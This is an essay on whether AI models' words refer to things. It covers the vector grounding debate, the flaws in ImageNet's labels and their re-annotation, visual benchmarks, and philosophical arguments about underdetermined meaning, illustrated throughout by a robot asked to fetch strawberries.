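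Mandelkern and Linzen and Bender and Koller could both be right, because they ask different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to things, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and what they refer to. The woman who says "beech" refers to beeches, but if asked to fetch a beech leaf from a wood, she might well return with an elm leaf. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the historical account but similarly objects that it leaves out what inside the model would let inherited reference guide its behaviour.

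### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a list of numbers inside a model, which a computer handles purely by arithmetic, could be about anything in the world without a person to interpret it. They call this the *vector grounding problem*. Their answer comes from theories that philosophers devised for animal brains, which hold that what an internal state represents depends on its function. A state has to meet two conditions to refer to something.

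The *information condition* requires that the state carry information about the thing because of some causal connection between them, and that the system use the state for that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only to something that uses it as a sign of fire.

The *function condition* is that carrying this information is what the state is for. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. Learning can give an internal state a function in a similar way. This condition makes mistakes possible. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, so when an optical illusion sets them off where there is no edge, their firing is a mistake, which it would not be if they had no function.

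Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text meets the information condition fairly easily. Strawberries affected people, who wrote about them, and that text shaped the model. The model is connected to strawberries only through other people, but people are connected to many things in the same way. For example, people can talk about enriched uranium even though hardly anyone has been near it.

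The function condition is harder to meet, because training rewards only predicting the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training can sometimes produce internal states with a function beyond prediction. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of which squares were empty and which held each player's pieces. When researchers altered this record so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position.

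Coelho Mollo and Millière expect words learned from text alone to refer to things only in limited areas. The game Othello is an especially favourable case because the list of moves completely determines what is on the board, whereas no amount of text determines what is in a particular fruit bowl.

They have more confidence in the later training that rewards answers people judge to be good. If the judges prefer factually accurate answers, this training favours internal states that help the model say true things, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Those states therefore acquire the function of carrying information about the world, even if the model still makes mistakes.

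The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model's words are about anything, since models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a model is doesn't determine whether its words are about anything, and that quite simple animals have internal states with content.

A more serious worry is that a good enough fake strawberry can fool these judges, just as it fools people who label examples. Training would then favour states that respond to whatever the judges take for strawberries, and it would be unclear whether the function of those states is to track strawberries or to track the judges' opinion. The two differ when the judges are wrong, which is when someone would want the machine to be more accurate than the judges.

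CLIP is a model that learned to match photographs with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it meets the theory's function condition, because the only standard of success in its training was the matching itself. They conclude that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to refer to things. The theory has the strange consequence that a chatbot which has never processed an image may refer to strawberries while CLIP does not, although only CLIP could help someone find one in a pile of photographs.

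### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways a person with a question can arrive at claims about the world. She can interpret what people have written, or she can ask a model and interpret its output. She can also draw on her own experience of the world, for which the model has no equivalent.

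For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the claims that she could ideally draw from reliable human sources, and let P_AI(*h*) be the claims she finds in the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that it contains nothing the human sources would not support. Anything extra is a hallucination. Because human sources set the standard, an answer can be sound and still false. If everyone had mistaken fool's gold for gold, a model that repeated the mistake would pass.

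Harnad agrees that models depend on grounding they don't have, but he calls this cheating, with "a superhuman database of crib notes", and thinks "circumvent" is too kind a word for it. People learn from text too, but they build on words they have already grounded. A language model has no such words, so in his view it cannot use definitions to ground new ones. To explain why models still do so well, Harnad suggests in *Language Writ Large* that they may be helped by regularities in language itself that emerge only at the scale of these models.

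Harnad largely agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about the facts. All three accept that a model trained only on text is connected to strawberries only through people, but they disagree about whether that connection is enough. The uranium example helps Coelho Mollo and Millière less than it first appears to. Someone who has never seen uranium has seen metal and lifted heavy things, and can understand a description of uranium in those terms. A model trained only on text has learned all its words secondhand. The example shows that a speaker can borrow some words from others, but it would take a further argument to show that a speaker could borrow all of them.

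### Matches between languages and between text and images

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that it is premature to dismiss language models for lack of grounding, and that researchers should study the models' internal representations. One way to do this is to compare the representations that different systems have formed separately.

Suppose one program learns vectors for English words from English text, and another learns vectors for French words from French text. The distances between words may form a similar pattern in both sets, even though the numbers themselves will have nothing in common because training starts from random values. For example, "strawberry" may be placed among the English words much as "fraise" is among the French ones. A researcher can then look for a simple operation, such as a rotation, that lines up the two patterns, and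 make a dictionary by pairing the words that end up close together. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who translated effectively between languages this way without being given any matched word pairs.

Bender and Koller discussed this work and wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated texts, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Accurate translation plausibly doesn't require knowing what the words refer to. The method connects English words to French words, and a reader who knew neither language could use the resulting dictionary without learning what a strawberry is.

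Matches between text and images are more relevant, because a photograph shows the thing itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews several. In one study, Aho and colleagues gave a program a small set of words matched with images, then two new words and two new images to pair up. The program chose the pairing in which the new words were related to the matched words in the same way as the new images were related to the matched images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 matched words and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the matched words were ones that children learn early.

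Schnaus and colleagues gave their program no matching pairs. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten groups of images, few enough for a computer to try them all. In small tests of this kind, the assignment that best preserved the pattern of similarities was up to 100% correct. With a faster method, they correctly labelled 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Guessing would get 10% right.

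This comes close to the test with unconnected text and photographs that Bender and Koller called impossible. It was easier in some ways, since the program only had to match ten given names to ten kinds of picture and did not have to count jumping dogs. The program also got almost half the photographs wrong. But it did far better than chance, so the claim that one side of the relation between words and things reveals nothing about the other is too strong, at least for a learner that has pictures as well as text.

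Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained only on text recover much of the layout of colours, such as which ones are close to each other. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models given a handful of examples pairing colour names with numerical colour values could match the layout they had learned from text to the real one. A learner with a large body of text may therefore need much less direct experience than Harnad supposes, though colours are an unusually orderly case.

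A match in structure helps a learner find what a word refers to, but does not by itself determine what the word refers to. Text from Earth and Twin Earth could have exactly the same structure, and "water" would still refer to different liquids. If two fruits were similar to everything else in the same ways, no comparison of patterns could show which name belonged to which. Putnam argued that a whole language can be reinterpreted without making any true sentence false. A word can also refer without having the right structure around it, as Luke's "Peano" does.

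It is also unclear why the structures match. Some researchers think that different systems are converging on a basic level of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject this and suggest that the shared structure could come from the training methods, the way human brains process information, or the data all coming from people living on Earth. A structure that reflects human life on Earth would be good enough for fetching strawberries.

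### Armstrong's test and the strawberry

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a practical test that avoids much of this argument. He considers a symbol inside a system grounded if it reliably tracks what it refers to across many environments.

Suppose an engineer can see whether a robot's internal symbol for "strawberry in front of me" is on, and can check separately whether a strawberry is there. She tests the robot in kitchens, fields and shops, in bad light, and with raspberries and plastic fruit. If the symbol is on when there is a strawberry and off when there isn't, it is grounded, at least in those conditions. If plastic strawberries also turn it on, it tracks something more like "small, red and strawberry-shaped". The test applies equally to symbols and vectors, and it makes grounding a matter of degree.

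A model with no camera can be tested only through someone's reports. Its internal state may track the strawberry very well if an honest person describes what is on the table, but it will track the false description if the person lies. This fits the view that such a model's connection to the world is secondhand, and it also shows that a secondhand connection can be good enough to use.

The test requires the engineer to already know what counts as a strawberry and to choose the environments. A robot that is reliable in a thousand kitchens may still fail in the next one, especially if somebody there is trying to fool it.

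Some of the philosophical disputes would make no difference to which fruit the robot brings. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose numbers, by coincidence, match those of a trained one. They hold that the trained model's states refer to things and its double's do not, because the double has no training history. But if an engineer connected each of them to the same robot, they would behave identically. The dispute affects only how we describe what happened. If both brought a plastic strawberry, then on their view only the trained model would have made a mistake, because the double's states don't refer to anything it could be mistaken about. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries, a robot that relied on the model could still bring a raspberry.

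Other disputes do affect the result in practice. One is whether the structure of text is enough to pick out objects. The evidence so far suggests that a learner can partly do this from text alone, and can do it better with a few examples. Another is whether Harnad is right that a learner needs to handle things and be corrected. If he is, developers should focus on giving the learner practice with real fruit.

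A symbol that passes Armstrong's test is still useful only if it affects what the robot does. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot control system in simulated scenes. When only the instruction identified the task, the system followed it in 97% of trials. In other scenes, the layout had also identified the task during training, and when the researchers changed the instruction, the system followed it in none of the trials. A second system followed the changed instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither the old task nor the new one in 42%. The first system had learned to ignore the words in those scenes, whatever they referred to, because the layout had made them redundant during training.

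## What image databases say an object is

Photographs can supply some of what text leaves out. A reader whose dictionary defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit" can't tell them apart, but a few labelled pictures would show her the difference. ImageNet, the photograph collection that Bujwid and Sullivan paired with Wikipedia articles, is the clearest example of combining a dictionary with pictures to define objects. Its makers took their categories and definitions from WordNet and paid people to check whether photographs matched them.

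### From definitions to photographs

WordNet groups words that share a meaning into *synsets* and gives each synset a short definition. It has about 80,000 noun synsets. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each.

After choosing a synset, ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of it. WordNet defines "whippet" as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they searched for "whippet" and then added broader terms from the definition to get "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average, but only about 10% of image search results at the time showed the right thing.

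So they hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to sort the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and decided whether each picture contained an object of that kind. The instructions encouraged workers to accept objects that were partly hidden or in a cluttered scene, so that the collection would be varied.

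Workers often disagreed, more about some categories than others. Deng and colleagues had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each synset, and used the results to work out how far to trust later votes. If two workers accepted a picture and nobody rejected it, the chance that it was right was 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. For some synsets no picture won a majority, which the researchers took as a sign that those synsets were hard to illustrate. A separate group checked a sample of the mammal and vehicle pictures and judged 99.7% of them correct.

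By 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Most researchers use a smaller version, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, more than a million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures for testing models. Each picture has one label. Russakovsky and colleagues chose the categories so that none stood above another in WordNet's hierarchy, to prevent overlaps such as "dog" and "whippet".

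Each picture's label came from the search that found it, and workers could only accept or reject that label. A worker who was shown a kayak and asked whether it was a canoe could not answer "kayak". The same photograph could also be accepted under two labels if two searches found it. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that 797 validation pictures are exact copies of training pictures but have different labels.

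### Where the definitions and the pictures came apart

WordNet defines "tiger cat" as "a cat having a striped coat". Kisel and colleagues found that ImageNet's pictures for this category include striped house cats, South American wild cats and many tigers. The striped house cats also fit ImageNet's "tabby" category, which WordNet defines as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". The wild cats fit another WordNet sense of "tiger cat". The workers who accepted the tigers may not have been careless, since a tiger is a member of the cat family with a striped coat.

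Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of the caption-matching model CLIP, on the training pictures to see how much the categories overlapped. Each column of the table covers the pictures with one ImageNet label and shows which labels OpenCLIP assigned to them.

| The model's answer | Labelled "tabby" | Labelled "tiger cat" | Labelled "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tabby" | 76.4% | 57.2% | 0.1% |
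| "Tiger cat" | 8.5% | 6.9% | 0% |
| "Tiger" | 0% | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| Something else | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.7% |

The model agreed with the label "tiger cat" for only 6.9% of the pictures. Some of the disagreement could be the model's error, but it recognised the pictures in the tiger category almost perfectly. Kisel and colleagues therefore consider 23.8% a fair estimate of the share of "tiger cats" that are really tigers.

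WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens for focusing sunlight to start a fire, but the pictures in the "sunglass" category show sunglasses, which already had their own category. A worker who read the definition closely should have rejected these pictures, so presumably many workers went by the familiar-looking word instead of the definition. A robot that learned "sunglass" from these pictures would fetch dark glasses when asked for a sunglass to light a campfire.

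"Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories, although people now use the words interchangeably. WordNet's definitions also overlap: a laptop is a portable computer that fits on a lap, and a notebook is a small portable computer. OpenCLIP labeled 44.6% of the laptops as notebooks and 17.2% of the notebooks as laptops, which Kisel and colleagues describe as not far from random guessing.

ImageNet's training pictures for "canoe" are mostly of canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in. The validation pictures, which the makers collected later by a similar method, contain only kayaks, which have no category of their own. A model that recognized canoes perfectly would therefore find none in the validation pictures. When Kisel and colleagues gave OpenCLIP the name "kayak" in place of "canoe", its accuracy on the category rose from 48% to 100%.

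An expert who examined four categories of weasel-like animals also found many errors, so the examples above may not be unusually bad. The labels were right for 68% of the pictures labelled as minks, 44% of those labelled as weasels, 32% of those labelled as polecats and 2% of those labelled as black-footed ferrets. Only one of the validation pictures in the last category showed a black-footed ferret, and 80% showed domestic ferrets.

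These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.7% that Deng and colleagues reported. They checked different pictures, including many from easier categories. But checkers also find only the errors they can recognize. If most people can't tell a domestic ferret from a black-footed one, they will make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't remove it. Kisel and colleagues conclude that, where labels must be highly accurate, one expert is more useful than any number of ordinary workers.

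### Labelling the pictures again

Several groups had tried to correct the validation labels, each interpreting the categories in its own way. Kisel and colleagues compared their results and found that more than one group had reviewed 57.2% of the pictures. The reviewers had all agreed on the label for only 33% of the validation set.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, redid the labelling from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, none of them professional experts in the subject matter, and divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its pictures, read about the objects, and wrote a working definition of each category. She then went through the pictures one at a time, drawing a box around each object and naming it. She could see suggestions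 from two models and consult iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs of wildlife. The researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same pictures without telling them, to see whether their labels matched.

They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures needed more than one label. One picture labelled only "computer mouse" also showed a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, among other things. The label was correct, but a learner who had only that label would have to work out which part of the picture it referred to.

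The figure of 33.3% depends on how closely the annotators look. They first tried to label every visible object, but some were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings. Volkov and colleagues then limited the labels to objects that stand out at first sight. Earlier studies had found that between 11% and 21.6% of pictures had several labels.

### Toy guns and mirror images

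Volkov and colleagues had assumed that they could write adequate guidelines in advance because they already knew so much about ImageNet's faults. But new questions kept coming up in the annotators' group chat, and each answer meant revising definitions that people were already using.

Some definitions had to change because they no longer described the pictures. WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to the spike of a grain plant, but most of the photographs showed corn, on the cob or in other forms. The team preferred renaming a category to discarding pictures, so the new definitions describe what the category contains. This reverses the original procedure, in which the definition was supposed to determine which pictures belonged.

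The annotators also asked about cases the definitions didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Excluding all imitations would leave categories such as "triceratops" empty, because every picture of one shows a model or a drawing. But most people would care about the difference between an imitation and the real thing, and the ordinary label alone would hide it. Volkov and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary label and added a mark: *rendition* for toys, drawings and other imitations, and *reflection* for things seen in a mirror or in water. A woollen cucumber, for example, gets the labels "cucumber" and "wool" and the *rendition* mark.

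By the same rule, a plastic strawberry would count as a strawberry and have the rendition mark. A robot's developers could use the mark to exclude such objects for a cook and allow them for a stage manager, but they can't learn from the database which to do. The marks exist only for the 50,000 validation pictures, while the million or so training pictures still have the original labels.

In a few cases, even a careful look at the picture was not enough to identify the object. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from an American sidewinder. The annotators identified the snake as a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In two other pictures, the white cream on someone's skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and the annotators relied on whether the person seemed to be at a beach or a festival.

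### When the annotators and a model disagreed

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team compared its new labels with those of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, during an earlier stage of the project that covered 625 of the categories. The team asked annotators to look again at the hardest pictures, those where the new labels contradicted the original ones. For each picture, the annotators saw four sets of labels in random order, without knowing which was which: their team's own, the original, GPT-4o's and another model's.

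Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the team, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time (for 52.6% of the pictures the team had given one label and 49.5% of those with several). They kept their own labels unchanged for 30.9% of the single-label pictures and 47.5% of the multi-label ones. For the rest, they settled on something else.

These pictures were unusually difficult, so the result does not mean that GPT-4o was right half the time when it contradicted a person. The suggestions may also have influenced the annotators. But the annotators had trained for the task and had already labelled the pictures carefully once, so the number of corrections is striking. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models label pictures better together than alone, and are now checking the whole set again with suggestions from newer models.

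This makes ImageNet a less independent authority than it was. If models help write the labels that researchers use to judge models, a mistake the models share may go unnoticed. Volkov and colleagues raise this concern about newer tests labelled entirely by models.

### Three kinds of fault

ImageNet has three kinds of error, which need different remedies. A *wrong label* is a mistake about what a picture shows, such as "black-footed ferret" for a domestic ferret or "pier" for a suspension bridge. Someone who knows more can correct it. Scattered mistakes probably do a learner little harm, but a consistent one can teach it the wrong concept, as when four in five pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" show the same other animal.

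Knowing more doesn't help with a *category that has no clear boundary*. No expert can discover whether a small portable computer is really a laptop or a notebook, because there is nothing further to find out. Volkov and colleagues treat the two words as interchangeable when they score a model. This does no harm, since few people who asked for a laptop would object to a notebook. "Weasel" is harder to settle, because British speakers usually mean one of a few small species and American speakers may mean any member of the family. Whichever definition the database adopts will be wrong for some speakers.

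A label can also be correct but not what people call the thing. ImageNet has a category called "sorrel" for horses of that colour, but most people know sorrel as a plant. Kisel and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenCLIP recognised none of the pictures in this category under the name "sorrel" and 98% of them under the name "common sorrel horse". The model could evidently recognise the horses but did not link them to the word "sorrel" alone. A robot that relied on ImageNet would look for a horse when asked to fetch sorrel, although the person probably wanted the plant.

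Correcting ImageNet's labels can take them further from ordinary usage, because experts do not always use words as other people do. Deng and colleagues cite research by Eleanor Rosch and Barbara Lloyd, who found that people tend to name things at a middle level, saying "bird" rather than "sparrow" or "vertebrate". ImageNet deliberately covers the more specific levels too, which makes it more useful for telling sparrows from finches but a poorer record of what people say.

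### How well models recognise things anyway

Despite these faults, models have learned most everyday categories. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's original labels, had predictions that matched the corrected labels on 91.5% of the pictures that needed only one label. When the original label for one of these pictures was wrong, the model's prediction was still correct 36% of the time, with 1,000 categories to choose from. The faults are unevenly spread. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 categories that overlap or are easily confused with others, and OpenCLIP's accuracy was 73.5% on those and 86.6% on the other 849.

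Better labels help. In 2009 Deng and colleagues found that a simple recognition method worked better with pictures that workers had approved than with the raw search results. Corrected labels also show that some models were better than they had seemed. When Volkov and colleagues scored models against the new labels, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and the open model Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since a model can now name any of several objects in a picture.

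Under the same lenient scoring, EVA-02's accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%. It had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects, so it was already getting credit for matching some of the mistakes in the labels. A model can learn what labellers accept as well as what an object is, and even labels without mistakes would fit more than one concept.

Today's leading models learn from far more than ImageNet, and they answer most simple questions about pictures correctly. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared eleven strong models with people. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people got right, all eleven models got about half (261) right, and only two were missed by nine or more models. There were also 18 questions that every model got right and at least half of the people got wrong.

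But a robot that fetches things has to be right every time, and most tests do not measure that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people would find easy, some in text and some about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

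On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family as passed only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time. But the drop matters in practice, because somebody who relies on a robot every day will notice the individual failures.

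The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they favoured failures that people would find absurd.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols. Other recent tests also found many visual errors. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16.0% of 2,876 visual questions in each of three attempts, though the researchers had not yet added the stronger GPT-6-Astra. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested intuitive judgements about scenes and attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to visual perception.

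In most of these errors, the model could probably recognise the objects involved. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs, for example, can usually recognise a mug. But in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, 20% of the failures came from mistaking one object, person or role in the scene for another, and a further 21% came from missing a decisive detail. A robot that misses the moulded seam on a plastic strawberry will bring the wrong thing even if it learned from perfect labels.

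## Why the same examples fit many meanings

Even if every label and definition in ImageNet were correct, so that each picture labelled "strawberry" showed a strawberry, a learner could still form the wrong concept. The pictures and definitions would fit several incompatible meanings equally well, a problem called *underdetermination*.

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could apply to all dogs, all dalmatians, all animals, all spotted things, or Max alone. It could also apply to the front half of a dog, to all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse, or to dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later. Even two-year-olds usually learn such words from a few examples. Something other than the examples must keep them from choosing the stranger meanings, because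 the examples fit those meanings too.

Philosophers have studied such rival meanings mainly through four arguments, which would cause a robot quite different amounts of trouble.

### Gavagai

W. V. Quine asked how a linguist would translate a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests her guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to an owl. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a second linguist could write down "undetached rabbit part" and find that the same answers supported his translation just as well. This is because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one.

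The first linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she first has to translate "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. Philosophers still dispute whether a translator could keep making such adjustments indefinitely.

So far, Quine's argument needs only the premises that the linguist's sole evidence is what people say and do in observable circumstances, and that this evidence fits translations that disagree about what a word refers to. He then adds that the physical facts settle every genuine question about meaning, and that the relevant physical facts are facts about behaviour. If those facts leave the question open, there is no right answer for the linguist to discover. Critics object that speakers would then not know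 what they meant by their own words. Even if Quine is wrong and there is a right answer, lookup resources still face a problem, because a machine that learns from examples, like the linguist, has evidence that fits more than one meaning.

For strawberries, the difficulty is usually harmless. A robot that took "strawberry" to mean "undetached strawberry part" would still bring a whole strawberry, since the part has to be attached to the rest. If someone asked for two, it might bring only one, because a single strawberry has many undetached parts. Its trainers could correct that, though Quine would say they might only have taught it an equally odd meaning of "two". Either way, the robot would then bring the right number of strawberries.

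### Grue

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to green things until some time *t* and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before *t* fits both "green" and "grue". A learner who expects later emeralds to be green must therefore have some reason beyond those emeralds for preferring "green".

"Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on which words the learner starts with. His word "bleen" applies to blue things until *t* and green things afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until *t* and bleen afterwards", so for her "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

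The label "strawberry" could mean strawberries in photographs taken before 2027 and raspberries in photographs taken later. Every label in a collection finished in 2026 would fit this meaning. Nobody expects a model to learn it, but the same problem arises with any condition that the examples happen to share. If all the strawberries in the collection are red, then "strawberry" and "red strawberry" fit equally well, and the difference matters once the model has to label a white one.

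### Following a rule

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke turned the question on the speaker herself. Suppose she has never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. If she says she was following a rule for counting out two heaps, he can ask the same question about "counting". She may reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would say is not always what she ought to say. Her dispositions are also finite, while the rule for addition covers all numbers, including those too long for her to add in a lifetime.

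Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the speaker considered alone determines which rule she meant. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepted this and held that people can still speak of right and wrong answers because members of a community check each other's use of words. Many philosophers reject the sceptic's conclusion, and many doubt that Wittgenstein held it.

A speaker who has called thousands of fruits "strawberries" is in the same position when she sees a fruit unlike any she has seen before. Defining her meaning as whatever she would call a strawberry doesn't help, because she would also apply the word to a fake that fooled her. A developer who defined a robot's goal as "whatever the model labels a strawberry" would make the same mistake, because the robot could then never be wrong about strawberries.

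### Reinterpreting a whole language

Hilary Putnam's argument covers every word at once. In a small example, a table holds a red strawberry with a blue mug to its right. We can swap the two objects in what every word of the language refers to.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the strawberry" | the strawberry | the mug |
| "the mug" | the mug | the strawberry |
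| "is red" | applies to the strawberry | applies to the mug |
| "is blue" | applies to the mug | applies to the strawberry |
| "is to the left of" | holds of the strawberry and the mug, in that order | holds of the mug and the strawberry, in that order |

"The strawberry is red" is still true, because "the strawberry" now refers to the mug and "red" now applies to the mug. "The mug is red" is still false. The same method works for any number of objects. Let *I* be the usual interpretation and let *π* be any one-to-one rearrangement of everything there is. The new interpretation *J* gives each name *a* the referent *π*(*I*(*a*)), and applies each predicate *F* to the rearranged versions of the things it applied to before. Then

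*J*(*a*) ∈ *J*(*F*) exactly when *I*(*a*) ∈ *I*(*F*),

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. So do the sentences that people build from simple ones with "not", "and" and "every".

The argument assumes only that the evidence consists of which sentences are true, and that nothing else determines what the words refer to. More text does not help, because the swap also preserves the truth value of each new sentence. Suppose somebody adds "'Strawberry' refers to the fruit that causes people to say 'strawberry'". The swap reinterprets "refers", "fruit" and "causes" along with everything else, so the sentence remains true. Putnam held that if we do not interpret our languages, nothing does.

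The second premise is the weak point. A causal connection between strawberries and a word differs from a sentence about that connection. When a robot's camera receives light from a strawberry and its gripper closes on the fruit, reinterpreting a description of these events does not change them. A robot connected to the world in this way will not bring a mug merely because someone could reinterpret its language. But the connection does not rule out the other rival meanings. The camera receives the same light from a strawberry as from its undetached parts, and before 2027 it would receive nothing that counted against the date-dependent meaning.

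Extra evidence can eliminate any particular grue-like meaning. A few photographs from 2027 would rule out a meaning that changes that year, but not one that changes in 2028. The speaker's answers would never distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, though the robot's user can mostly ignore that difference. Kripke's problem would remain even if a learner matched everything a speaker had ever said, because it concerns what makes the next answer correct.

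### Are some meanings more natural than others?

David Lewis argued that the world itself helps settle what words refer to, an idea philosophers call *reference magnetism*. Some properties are *natural*, meaning that the things that have them really are of one kind, as bits of gold are and grue things are not. When several interpretations fit how people use a word, the correct one assigns it the most natural referent. On this view, "green" means green rather than grue, and "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

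The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the 1970s Lewis was suspicious of any method that claimed to settle the gavagai question objectively. He introduced naturalness after Putnam's argument persuaded him that adding more description could not fix reference. Naturalness depends on the referents themselves, whatever anyone has written about them, so it does not add another sentence that could be reinterpreted.

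The theory gives a plausible answer for strawberries, which share a biology that plastic copies lack. It is less helpful for "laptop" or "ripe enough to eat", where the boundary seems to depend on people's habits and purposes. Lewis also treated it as a basic fact that some properties are perfectly natural, so he offered no procedure an engineer could use to measure naturalness.

His theory is also about what words refer to, and a speaker can refer to the right thing and still fetch the wrong one, as with the beech leaf. Naturalness can help a robot only if the robot's way of learning favours natural meanings.

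### What children assume about new words

Quine accepted that a working linguist would choose "rabbit". In a passage that *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes, he said she follows the maxim that a short expression probably refers to an enduring object that moves as a whole against its background. He denied only that the maxim has an objective basis.

Children seem to follow something similar. Xu and Tenenbaum describe two assumptions that the psychologist Ellen Markman proposed. The first, the *whole-object constraint*, is that a new noun names an entire object rather than a part or property of it. The second, the *taxonomic constraint*, is that the noun names a kind of thing, which rules out "all running things" and "all dogs except Labradors". In Markman's experiments, three-year-olds who heard a new word for a German shepherd applied it to a poodle rather than a bone, although dogs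 and bones go together. In an experiment by Barbara Landau and colleagues, two-year-olds extended new words to objects of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour.

These assumptions are useful, but they can be wrong. A child who goes by shape may well apply "strawberry" to a plastic replica. And if children never relaxed the whole-object constraint, they could not learn words such as "stem".

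Goodman used the term *overhypothesis* for an assumption that guides many later guesses. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) gives the example of children who learn that dogs bark and infer that all animals of the same kind make the same sound. AI researchers call such an assumption an *inductive bias*.

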